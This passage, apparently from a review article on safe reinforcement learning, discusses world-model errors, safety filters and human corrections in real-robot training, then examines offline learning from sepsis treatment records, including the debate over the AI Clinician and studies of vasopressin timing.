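Bhamidipaty and colleagues summarise three well-known ways to apply this to a learned model. MOPO lowers the predicted reward wherever the models in an ensemble disagree. MOReL stops a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold, so the agent can't benefit from anything the model predicts beyond that point. COMBO lowers the estimated value of states and actions outside the data, without measuring uncertainty explicitly. All three keep the agent close to the recorded data, and so give up some of the model's ability to generalise, which is a large part of its appeal. MOPO and MOReL also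 depend on their uncertainty estimates, so they can miss an error when all the networks in an ensemble make the same wrong prediction.

A pessimistic safety filter can prevent failures but also stop a robot from finishing its task. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compared safety filters on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. One of the filters, UNISafe, treats every unfamiliar state as unsafe. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model's predictions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often made the arm stall before it finished the task. They point out that an arm can try again after stalling, but cannot undo a failure. For a robot that handles fragile objects, more stalling may be acceptable in exchange for fewer failures.

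An agent can also be pessimistic in only some of its behaviour. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) proposes a method that keeps the final policy cautious but uses real interactions to improve the model. This should eventually let the agent do more, although collecting the extra data brings back some of the risk.

### Repairing the model

People can often spot a wrong prediction without knowing how to do the task themselves. If a model predicts that a box will fly into a robot's hand, anyone can see the mistake. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this ability to repair models. A person picks the more realistic of two predicted sequences, and training then makes the model more likely to predict that one. The person has to judge realism rather than success. Someone asked to pick the better route through a maze might choose one that passes through a wall, because it reaches the goal in three steps instead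 of seven.

Most of RENEW's questions are about predictions on which the models in an ensemble disagree. In mazes of 10 × 10 squares, 1,600 answers raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the model, while evenly spread questions made it slightly worse. Building a model from scratch this way is much less practical, since it took about a million answers to match a model trained on 1,000 real steps.

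These results come from small, simple worlds, and the answers came from a program that knew the true rules, not from people. RENEW chooses its questions based on where its networks disagree, so it could also miss errors that all the networks share. The experiments measured the model's accuracy, not the behaviour of agents trained in it. A maze model that is right 97% of the time may still let an agent walk through one particular wall, and an agent trained in that model could learn to use the error as a shortcut.

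Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead correct the model with recordings from the real system. They give the model the starting image and the actions from a recording, and train a second network to distinguish the predicted sequence from the real one. The model then learns to reduce the difference. The second network processes several parts of the sequence together because, when a gripper closes, its fingers may hide the object, and only the lift shows whether the grip held.

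In a simulated test, the original model scored a failed action sequence above a successful one in about 29% of pairs, and the corrected model did so in about 15%. This error rate almost directly measures how often a model reverses rankings, though of single action sequences rather than whole policies. The method needs recordings of failures as well as successes, because a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to predict too good an outcome when a policy makes a mistake. Collecting those recordings means letting the robot fail.

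### Checking predictions while the robot is running

Even a repaired model can be wrong during use, for instance because the floor is wet. Cao and Bansal propose a safety filter that checks for such errors. At each step, the filter compares the state the model predicted with the state it infers from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, then finds the most dangerous state within that radius. If that state is too dangerous, a backup policy takes over.

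The filter adjusts the radius so that the error exceeds it in about one step out of five. The radius is a percentile of past errors, and that percentile rises by 4 points when an error is larger than the radius and falls by 1 point when it isn't. An upper limit on the radius keeps the filter from stopping the robot over states that could never occur.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, because all its networks had learned from the same recordings of a dry road. Another filter, which checks whether its safety estimates are consistent with each other, didn't react in time either. The car crashed into an obstacle with both filters. The new filter detected the larger errors and steered the car away.

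Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials in which a real arm replayed recorded attempts, some successful and some failed, to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they delayed the camera images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. Because the arm was replaying fixed movements, these trials don't show whether the filter would make a robot stall in normal use.

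Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter only reacts to errors and has no formal safety guarantee. It can't help if the first large error is itself the accident. They do prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is loose. With the settings for the real arm, the bound is 45% of steps plus a small term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The bound also assumes that the robot's situation resembles the runs used to set up the filter, which may not be true when something unexpected happens.

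### Using the real world sparingly

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* accepts that agents exploit errors in simulators and that models can generate things that aren't real, but argues that most practice should take place in a learned model. It proposes that agents act in the real world only occasionally, to collect data and test their policies, and that the data are used to update both the model and the policy. The humanoid project followed roughly this plan, and its repeated corrections are a good argument for it, because without them the policy would have kept reaching for a box that moved by itself.

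The paper's case is strongest where real practice would be unacceptable. An agent learning to use a computer could empty a bank account or send emails that nobody can take back. In a learned copy of the software, it can press any button without real consequences, though the copy only approximates hidden processes such as payments. Hand-written simulators have similar gaps. Learning only from human demonstrations avoids exploration, but the resulting policies often perform badly in situations the demonstrations don't cover. A learned model that keeps improving looks attractive by comparison, and engineers can reuse it for many tasks.

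The paper also suggests testing policies in the model before running them on a real system, which would reduce harm directly by keeping the worst policies off that system. But when Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared success rates in their models with those in the original simulator, the uncorrected models overestimated success most for the weakest policies. A test in an uncorrected model is therefore least reliable for the policies it is most important to reject. The corrected model's estimates were much closer to the success rates in the original simulator.

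Correcting the model also led to better policies on a real robot. Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on four tasks, including stacking cups and inserting a test tube, with 50 test trials per task. Practising in the uncorrected model raised the average success rate by 8 percentage points over the starting policy, compared with 20 points for the corrected model. Even a flawed model was useful on average, at least for tasks like these, where a failure does little harm.

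The model had learned from 80 recorded runs on the real robot and stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the policy could move into situations the recordings didn't cover. A rare hazard would probably be missing from the recordings, so the policy could complete a million rollouts in the model without a failure and its engineers would still know almost nothing about that hazard.

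## What do robots trained in the real world show?

Robots can now learn some tasks on real hardware in a few minutes. If fewer interactions reliably meant less harm, we should see it in these robots. The evidence is hard to interpret because the robots that learn fastest also get the most help, and much of that help prevents accidents whether or not it speeds up learning.

### Shorter training runs

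As early as 2011, Deisenroth and Rasmussen's PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from less than 20 seconds of movement. Like SAMBA, it trained its policy in a Gaussian process model, which works well when a few positions and speeds describe the whole situation. Learning from camera images took far more experience. In 2018, Kalashnikov and colleagues trained a grasping policy on more than 580,000 real grasp attempts.

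SERL, released in 2024, cut this to hours or less for small tasks. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining many learning updates per real step, automatic resets and rewards based on camera images. SERL also learns from demonstrations, so it relies on both replay and people's experience. Its successor, HIL-SERL, adds a person who takes control when the arm goes wrong, and the agent learns from these corrections too.

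Part of the saving comes from easier tasks. Lei and colleagues note that tests of both systems typically limited wrist rotation, kept the gripper moving almost in a plane and used short tasks. These limits make training safer as well as faster, since an arm that can't twist its wrist freely has fewer ways to break something. They also make it hard to learn tasks such as pouring, which requires tilting a container.

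The automatic corrections that Liu and colleagues used for their plug-inserting arm can now replace human corrections on simple tasks. The table shows how long their system and HIL-SERL trained before succeeding in 50 of 50 test episodes, and how well SERL did after training for as long as their system did. Objects always started in the same place. SERL and HIL-SERL each had 20 demonstrations.

| Task | One demonstration, automatic corrections | HIL-SERL | SERL's successes after the same time as the first system |
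|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 min | 6 min | 20 of 50 |
| Insert a plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 6 of 50 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0 of 50 |
| Open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0 of 50 |

### Leaving risky exploration until last

RL-100 trains robots on harder tasks, such as pouring, folding towels and boxes, and making orange juice. Training has three stages. First, a policy learns to imitate human demonstrations. Next, the robot runs this policy, then stands still while engineers use the recordings to improve it, and the cycle repeats. The robot learns online only in the last stage, which is short and aimed at rare failures.

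The better of two policies that only imitated people succeeded in 67.8% of attempts on average. The second stage of RL-100 raised the success rate to 91.8%, and the final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes across eight tasks.

RL-100's efficiency comes from demonstrations and from reusing recorded runs. According to Lei and colleagues, the demonstrations anchor the policy in safe, human-like actions. The demonstrations probably lower h, the harm per interaction, as well as N, because the robot never goes through a phase of random movement.

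A juicing robot trained this way served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing or being retrained. Seven hours is a small sample. If the robot served someone every three minutes, it made about 140 juices, and by the rule of three its failure rate could be as high as about 2%. Even the longest series of tests, 250 successes in a row, is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2%. When the researchers changed the surroundings or the physics of a task, such as the friction of a surface, the success rate without retraining was about 90%.

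### Fleets that share experience

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. The policy started from earlier recordings, including failures, and people could step in during training. On the longer tasks, online training raised the average score from 0.79 to 0.91. The score gives half marks for a step that needed a second try. The online training took four hours and used about 60 hours of experience across the 16 robots.

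For safety, the 60 hours of total robot time matter more than the four hours that elapsed. If every robot does harm at the same rate per hour, 16 robots do about as much harm in four hours as one does in 60. A fleet shortens training without reducing the number of interactions, so it isn't more sample-efficient in the sense used here. It also gives people less time to react. Wang and colleagues send the updated policy to every robot after every 50 training steps, so a bad update would soon affect the whole fleet.

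*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots. Each robot trained for the same time on a given task, so a larger fleet also meant more data. In one task, the robot packs a phone and its accessories into a box and closes the lid. Training with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, in 120 tests on two robots that hadn't contributed any data.

The policy was first trained on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only marked each run as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a run failed, the system searched the successful runs for moments similar to roughly the last three seconds of the failed run, and trained the policy on those moments more often.

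The choice of what to replay mattered as much as the amount of data. With 16 robots, the policy reached 86.7% with the search for similar moments but only 64.2% without it, which was worse than before training. With eight robots, the policy got worse even with the search, perhaps because the successful runs didn't cover enough of the ways to fail.

In a working fleet, N and M in the formula count the same runs, because the robots learn while they do their job. Suppose the fleet has to pack 10,000 phones whether or not it learns. It would fail about 2,080 times at the initial failure rate and about 170 times at the final rate. Learning from a very large number of interactions can therefore reduce total harm, as long as exploration doesn't add many new failures.

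### A safety filter for a USB connector

In SEVI, published in October 2026, Shithil and Liu kept training time fixed and counted unsafe events, which makes it easier to separate h from N. A robot arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard without pressing too hard or touching certain parts of the board. Each method trained in three separate three-hour sessions, and each policy then made 50 test attempts.

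SEVI adds a safety filter to SERL. The filter consists of a safety critic and a recovery policy, both trained before the session starts. The critic is a network that estimates the risk of a violation, now or later, from the camera images, the state of the arm and a proposed action. The recovery policy moves the arm away from danger. It learned from 200 demonstrations in which people steered the arm from near-failures back to safer positions.

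The critic learns the risk of an action from

risk now = c + (1 − c) × γ × expected risk at the next step,

where c is 1 if the action causes a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the arm is certain to hit the board eight steps from now. The risk is then 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. The filter's limit for this task was 0.65, so it would step in 0.8 seconds before the collision.

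During training, the filter goes through the following steps ten times a second:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the risk of this action and the uncertainty of that estimate, which takes about 2.6 milliseconds.
3. If the risk is below 0.65 and the uncertainty is below 0.45, the arm carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. The task policy regains control once it proposes an action that passes both tests.
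5. The agent stores whichever action the arm carried out and learns from it.

The uncertainty test covers situations in which the critic predicts a low risk only because its training data contains nothing similar. SEVI's critic predicts a distribution of possible risk estimates, which should be wide where it has little data. An ensemble could also estimate this uncertainty but would take about three times as long. When Shithil and Liu trained the critic on more recordings from a region where failures occur, its uncertainty about that region fell.

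| Method | Success of the final policy | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL | 71% | 56 |
| SAC, a standard learning algorithm | 61% | 49 |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 70% | 37 |
| Earlier type of critic, same recovery policy | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI with the risk test only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI with both tests | 83% | 15 |

SERL and SEVI use the same learning algorithm and trained for the same time, but SERL had an unsafe event about every three minutes and SEVI had one every twelve, an almost fourfold difference. Since N was about the same, almost all of this difference must come from h.

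Learning speed by itself seems to have made little difference to safety. SERL learned more in three hours than SAC did but had slightly more unsafe events. With only three sessions each, the difference could be chance, and in two simulated tasks SERL had slightly fewer. As in the CRAX comparison, both methods trained for a fixed time, so the results don't measure the harm a fast learner could avoid by stopping early.

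The filter may also have sped up learning, because a recovery action puts the arm back where it can try again and the agent learns from what happens next. If so, safety improved sample efficiency here, which is the reverse of the usual argument. The risk test alone didn't speed up learning, since success with it was slightly lower than with SERL.

The table leaves out the data needed to prepare the filter. Besides the 200 recovery demonstrations, the critic needed recordings with labelled failures, and Shithil and Liu used 50 failed runs and 50 successful ones to set the two limits. Compared with SERL, the filter prevented 41 unsafe events per session. If each failed run did as much harm as one unsafe event, it took until the second session for the filter to prevent more harm than those 50 runs caused. However, people can stage failures gently, and they can reuse the filter whenever they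 train on the same task.

The filter is also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The critic detected 82% of unsafe runs in the familiar setup but only 57% when the researchers added distracting objects or changed the cable layout. Shithil and Liu don't claim that the filter guarantees zero violations.

In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, speed and safety came from different parts of the same method. One part rewards the robot for moving in the direction an imitation policy predicts, and the other pretrains the agent on demonstrations. With both parts, a real robot arm learned to pick up a block or open a drawer in about 7,000 to 8,000 steps, compared with about 12,000 for the other methods.

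Without the pretraining, the arm still learned faster than with IBRL, the algorithm the method builds on, but it left its permitted area or triggered a controller failure more often. IBRL had fewer of these events early on, partly because it was slower to engage with the task. The extra reward therefore sped up learning, and the pretraining made it safer. The size of these effects is uncertain because each method was run only twice.

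### What human corrections do

When a person takes over a robot arm that is about to hit something, they prevent an accident and show the agent what to do in the situation it handled badly. If the robot then learns quickly and breaks nothing, it is hard to tell whether it was safe because it learned quickly or because a person intervened.

The amount of human help can be large. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including USB insertion, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, a person controlled 54% of the training steps on average, and 77% for towel folding. They also tried SERL without any help on two of the tasks, and its success rate was zero on both.

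This affects what h means. Suppose the agent causes harm once in every 100 steps it controls, and the person once in every 10,000. If the person controls 54% of the steps, the average harm rate is about 1 in 215 steps, less than half the agent's own rate, although the agent is no safer than before. Once the person leaves, the residual failure rate depends only on the policy.

One could separate the two effects by letting people block dangerous actions while keeping their corrections out of the training data. The difference in learning speed would show how much the agent gains from the corrections as examples.

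Some kinds of human help might increase the risk. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, used a large pretrained model to judge from camera images whether a robot was making progress. Success on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Human help made learning about 50% more sample-efficient. People sometimes helped by placing the robot and the objects in positions where the policy often failed, so that it could practise there. Practising from these positions is a good way to learn from few episodes, but each of those episodes is more likely than usual to fail.

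Corrections can also teach an agent things that its reward leaves out. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to press a bell from above. The reward depends only on success, so the robot tends to rush and move sideways near the bell, which could tip the bell over. Whenever a person steps in, the method stores both the person's action and the one the robot had proposed. It then trains the policy towards the person's action and away from the robot's, for as long as the agent's own estimates favour the person's action. Using corrections this way should make both the training and the finished policy safer.

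### Replacing the supervisor

Liu and colleagues give the cost of labour as another reason to automate supervision, besides fatigue and slow reactions. The problem grows with the number of robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also tested a method in which people corrected the robots throughout training. As the fleet grew, success levelled off on two tasks and eventually fell on a third, possibly because the operators couldn't keep up.

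*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to learn more from each human takeover. A network learns to predict whether the operator will take over at the next step, and the method penalizes the policy for actions that make this likely. When a robot hand was learning to open a drawer, the operator's share of control at the end of training was 1.8%, compared with 11.3% without the network. In 20 tests without human help, the hand succeeded 19 times when trained with the network and 15 times when trained without it. These results come from one operator and one training run per task.

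Such a network learns what makes an operator step in, which may not be the same as danger. Yin and colleagues' operator followed a fixed rule and took over only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace. An operator who mostly reacts to a lack of progress, like those in *Q-OIL*, would teach the policy to avoid stalling, even when stalling is safest.

Lin and colleagues automate most of the corrections. Their system chooses among the learning policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a demonstration, and a program that carries out the steps of the task. Occasionally it stops intervening to test how much the policy can do without help. Average success was 90%, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL, and people controlled only 0.77% of the training steps.

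The robot still needed about as much help as before, because the two automatic controllers ran for another 55% of the steps. People mostly took over early in training, when the policy could still get into unsafe states. They controlled the robot for 0.77% of the steps, which is less than a minute of a two-hour run, but someone has to be there for the full two hours in case they need to take over.

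Automatic help can also cause trouble. When Liu and colleagues switched off the rule that frees a stuck arm but kept the one that steers it towards the demonstration, the arm learned less well than with no help, because the steering could bring it close to failure and leave it there. Lin and colleagues tested the complete system on a task in which the arm has to move a ring. In one run, the gripper closed without catching the ring. The system brought the arm back to the path of the single successful demonstration, which contained no example of a second attempt, and the arm carried out the rest of the movement with nothing in its grip.

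### Unsafe events and actual damage

None of these figures is a count of injuries or broken equipment. SEVI's unsafe events include pressing too hard and touching a forbidden part of the motherboard, whether or not anything broke. Takeovers depend on what an operator considers risky. In the 96-robot fleet, a fault occurred about every 22 minutes, or about once every 35 hours per robot, but the faults included problems such as a lost sensor connection.

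The difference matters because a method can have fewer unsafe events and still do more damage. If each of SERL's 56 events caused a $1 scratch, and 14 of SEVI's 15 did the same but the other ruined a $200 motherboard, SEVI would have caused almost four times as much damage. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the event counts can't rule it out. To settle the question, laboratories would have to record injuries, repairs and replaced parts per hour of training, along with the success rates they already publish.

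### Training in simulation first

Some researchers expect robots to do very little of their learning in the real world. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robot learning will follow the path of large language models, which first learned by imitating huge amounts of text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning.

Robots have no body of examples comparable to the internet to imitate, and Vedder thinks people can't feasibly correct a robot on every new task until it is reliable. Vedder proposes building copies of real scenes in conventional simulators, training robots there with reinforcement learning, and transferring what they learn to real machines.

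If Vedder is right, real-world sample efficiency will matter much less, because almost all the remaining harm would come from using the finished policy (q per use).

Current systems support part of this view. RL-100 and both fleets started from imitation, and RL-100's online stage was short and came last. Vedder also points to GPT-6 Astra, which learned from recordings of people's everyday actions and of remotely operated robots, and can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

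The main doubt concerns tasks that depend on touch. Lei and colleagues mention that simulation differs from reality in both appearance and physics. Yin and colleagues accept that an accurate simulator reduces real-world training, but argue that a new hand or a new task still requires some. If a simulated USB slot is slightly too wide, a policy can learn to push the connector in at an angle that would jam in a real slot. The humanoid that relied on a box jumping into its hand had practised in a learned model, but a policy can exploit incorrect friction in a conventional simulator in much the same way.

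The two sides disagree mostly about the last part of training. In RL-100, imitation and training on recorded runs raised the success rate to about 92%, and practice on the real robot removed the remaining failures. If simulators can reproduce failures like these, robots can learn to avoid them without risk. If not, robots will have to encounter them on real hardware, and the number of attempts they need will still matter.

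## What does healthcare show about learning from records instead of patients?

Hospitals can't let an agent learn by trial and error on patients the way a robotics laboratory can on plugs and drawers, but they have records of many past treatment decisions. Offline reinforcement learning uses only these records, so N in the formula N·h + M·q is zero and training harms nobody. Needing no new interactions doesn't make the method safe, though, because the finished policy can still harm patients. The average harm per use, q, is very hard to measure without trying the policy on them.

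*Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that ethics, privacy and practical difficulties leave most medical reinforcement learning systems little choice but to learn from existing records. Trials can randomise patients at several treatment decisions in a row, but they are expensive and complex, and raise their own ethical problems.

### How learning from records goes wrong

Much of the evidence concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give, and when.

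In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard learning algorithm to the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis. They divided each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, the agent chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible actions. The only reward comes at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

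The learned policies tended to give the sickest patients very little treatment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also describes a learned policy that treated severe sepsis less aggressively. This makes no medical sense, but sparse data can produce it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 very sick patients survived with aggressive treatment, and three of four survived with little treatment. The estimated survival rates are 50% and 75%, so the learner chooses little treatment based on only four patients. If no very sick patients had received little treatment, a neural network would still estimate how well it works, perhaps by extrapolating from milder cases in which little treatment usually goes well.

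A policy like this causes a distribution shift as soon as doctors follow it. Very sick patients would go untreated, which hardly ever happened in the records, and their condition might then develop in ways the records don't cover.

A second problem, hidden confounding, arises even for common treatments. A confounder is something that affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. If it is missing from the records, the learner can't adjust for it. Suppose 200 patients have identical measurements, but 100 of them look ill to an experienced doctor. A drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter, from 40% to 30% for those who look ill and from 8% to 6% for the rest. Doctors give it to 90 of the patients who look ill and 10 of those who don't.

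| | Patients who look ill | Patients who look well | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 90, of whom 30% die | 10, of whom 6% die | 27.6 of 100 |
| Did not receive the drug | 10, of whom 40% die | 90, of whom 8% die | 11.2 of 100 |

In the records, the drug seems to more than double the risk of death. A million more records of the same kind would produce the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval, so using data more efficiently doesn't help.

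An agent that could treat patients would eventually discover both kinds of mistake, but patients would be harmed in the process. An offline learner, like an agent practising in a fixed world model, never gets a result that contradicts its estimate.

The results also depend on choices that look like technical details. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. They kept the patients and the learning algorithm the same throughout, but repeated the clustering from different random starting points and learned a policy each time. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original in only about 26% of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

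In another experiment, the agent could decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, and it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

### Estimating how an untried policy would perform

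Before adopting a learned policy, a hospital would want to know how many patients would survive under it. Off-policy evaluation is an attempt to estimate this from records of how doctors treated past patients. The most common approach is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen.

For each patient, the weight is the product over all decisions of

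(probability of the recorded action under the new policy) / (probability of that action under the doctors' policy).

The estimated value of the new policy is the average of weight × outcome over all patients. For example, suppose that at a single decision, doctors give a drug to 25 of 100 patients and the new policy would give it to everyone. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and the others get 0, so the 25 treated patients represent all 100. If nothing important is missing from the records, the estimate is right on average.

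When treatment involves several decisions, the method can use few patients' records. If the new policy always picks a single action at each decision, one disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. Suppose doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of ten decisions. The chance of agreeing on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so only about ten of 10,000 patients would count toward the estimate. If three of those ten died, the estimated death rate would be about 30%, and one more death among them would raise it to about 40%.

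The estimated survival rate can even exceed 100%. Suppose 13 patients match and all of them survived. Each has a weight of 1,024, so the estimate is 13 × 1,024/10,000, or 133%. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the data grow.

The problem is at least as bad in real records. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but an average of only 25 received the treatment their learned policy would have chosen at every step. By the rule of three, even if all 25 had survived, the result would be consistent with a death rate of about 12%, and the rate among all the patients was only 21%. The matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for patients in general, because a shorter stay includes fewer decisions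 on which the doctors and the policy could differ. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common action matched just 167 patients.

In one version of the evaluation, never treating anyone seemed to be the best policy. Only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors match that policy, and doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill.

An alternative is to build a model of how patients respond and run the new policy in it. This uses all the data, but it brings back the problem of model exploitation. With the rewards Gottesman and colleagues used, a value of about 50 corresponds to no deaths, but their model gave the learned policy about 70.

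*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how useful it is to check such values against what actually happened. The researchers trained an offline learner to choose steroid doses, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. In the main database, the estimated value was 1.94 for the learned policy and 1.84 for the doctors' own. But 1,185 of the 3,070 patients died, so the doctors' average reward was about 0.23. The researchers also tried adding small rewards for daily improvement, but even the largest possible bonus over seven days would raise this average only to about 1.3. The estimates are therefore too high by many times the 0.1 difference between the two policies.

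### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known medical system of this kind, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (October 2018). It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston, using 750 states and the same kind of 25 actions. They estimated that its policy was reliably better than the doctors' on average. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors had given the doses the AI Clinician would have chosen.

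Deaths can rise as doses move away from a policy's recommendations even when the policy is useless. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal had contributed to an analysis by Gottesman and colleagues, published five months earlier, that found this pattern for a different learned policy. The analysis also found it for a policy that picked doses at random and one that never treated anybody. Most doses in the records are tiny compared with the largest, so almost any recommendation is close to zero on that scale. The patients whose doses were furthest from the recommendation were therefore those who received the largest doses, and they were the sickest to begin with.

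The AI Clinician also had little data for the number of situations it had to cover. Its 750 states and 25 actions made 18,750 combinations. If each patient contributed about 14 steps, there were 13 records per combination on average, from which it had to learn the probabilities of moving to any of 750 next states. Common treatments would have had many more records, and rare ones far fewer.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (February 2019) that, in the published results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than what the doctors did. They attributed this to the evaluation method. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. If the learned policy would have treated that patient differently, the patient gets zero weight in the policy's score, so the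 death doesn't count against it. A learned policy could therefore score well by differing from the doctors in the hardest cases.

They also objected to the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover because a doctor gave a vasopressor. The record may then show a normal average blood pressure and a vasopressor, and an agent could learn from it to give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure.

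Jeter and colleagues built their own version, with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients, because the code wasn't yet available. For one patient, their agent recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied the following month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They objected that nothing about the AI Clinician can be learned from one patient treated by a different model trained on different data. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs came from the healthiest patients, but denied that their own policy benefited in the same way, since on average it gave more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors did. They had also excluded rare actions. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more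 than 5% of the time.

Komorowski and colleagues are right about the re-creation, which shows how such a system can fail but not whether theirs did. The rest of their defence is weaker. A policy can give more vasopressor on average and still match the treatment of mostly healthier patients. If doctors chose the recommended action 5% of the time at each of three successive decisions, only 1 patient in 8,000 would have received all three.

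Komorowski and colleagues also tested their model of patients by simulating the doctors' policy, and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in reality. This is a good sign for the model, but it tests the model on the treatments doctors usually gave. The AI Clinician's value depends on what happens when patients are treated differently.

The two groups also disagreed, on medical grounds, about what to reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the agent to get some reward for keeping blood pressure up, because that is what the drugs are for. Komorowski and colleagues rewarded only survival, and cited trials in which improving a short-term measurement had led to worse survival later. Both groups agreed that the system wasn't ready for patients. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said that doctors would first have to test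 it prospectively.

### When should doctors start vasopressin?

Later studies have often addressed narrower questions. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined patients with dangerously low blood pressure from sepsis who were already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Each hour, the agent decided only whether to start a second drug, vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with hourly measurements such as blood pressure, which provided feedback before the end of a stay.

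The agent learned its rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, and Kalimouttou and colleagues tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, compared with the 31% in whom doctors started it. It would also have started vasopressin while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high when treatment matched the rule as when it didn't (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). For example, if 40% of patients died when treatment didn't match the rule, this ratio would mean that about 35% died when it did.

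This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had. A single yes-or-no choice should make it easier to find matching patients, and the result was consistent across three outside databases. Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked for hidden confounding in several ways, including by calculating how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. By a standard approximation for common outcomes, an unrecorded factor could fully explain an odds ratio of 0.81 if it were linked to both treatment and death with a risk ratio of about 1.5 each. A doctor's impression of how a patient looks could plausibly be linked that strongly to both.

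Randomised trials give a reason for caution. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors on reading AI studies, notes that trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04. That would lower a 40% death rate to 38%, and the true effect could be zero. The guide adds that the benefit might be larger with the right patients and timing, which the learned rule tries to choose. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

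A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho should show whether starting vasopressin earlier helps on average. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, each hospital switches between starting it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and starting it at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. A copy of the registry entry in BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a completion date of July 2026 for the main outcome, but the results don't seem to be out yet. The trial won't test the learned rule itself, which also uses each patient's other measurements.

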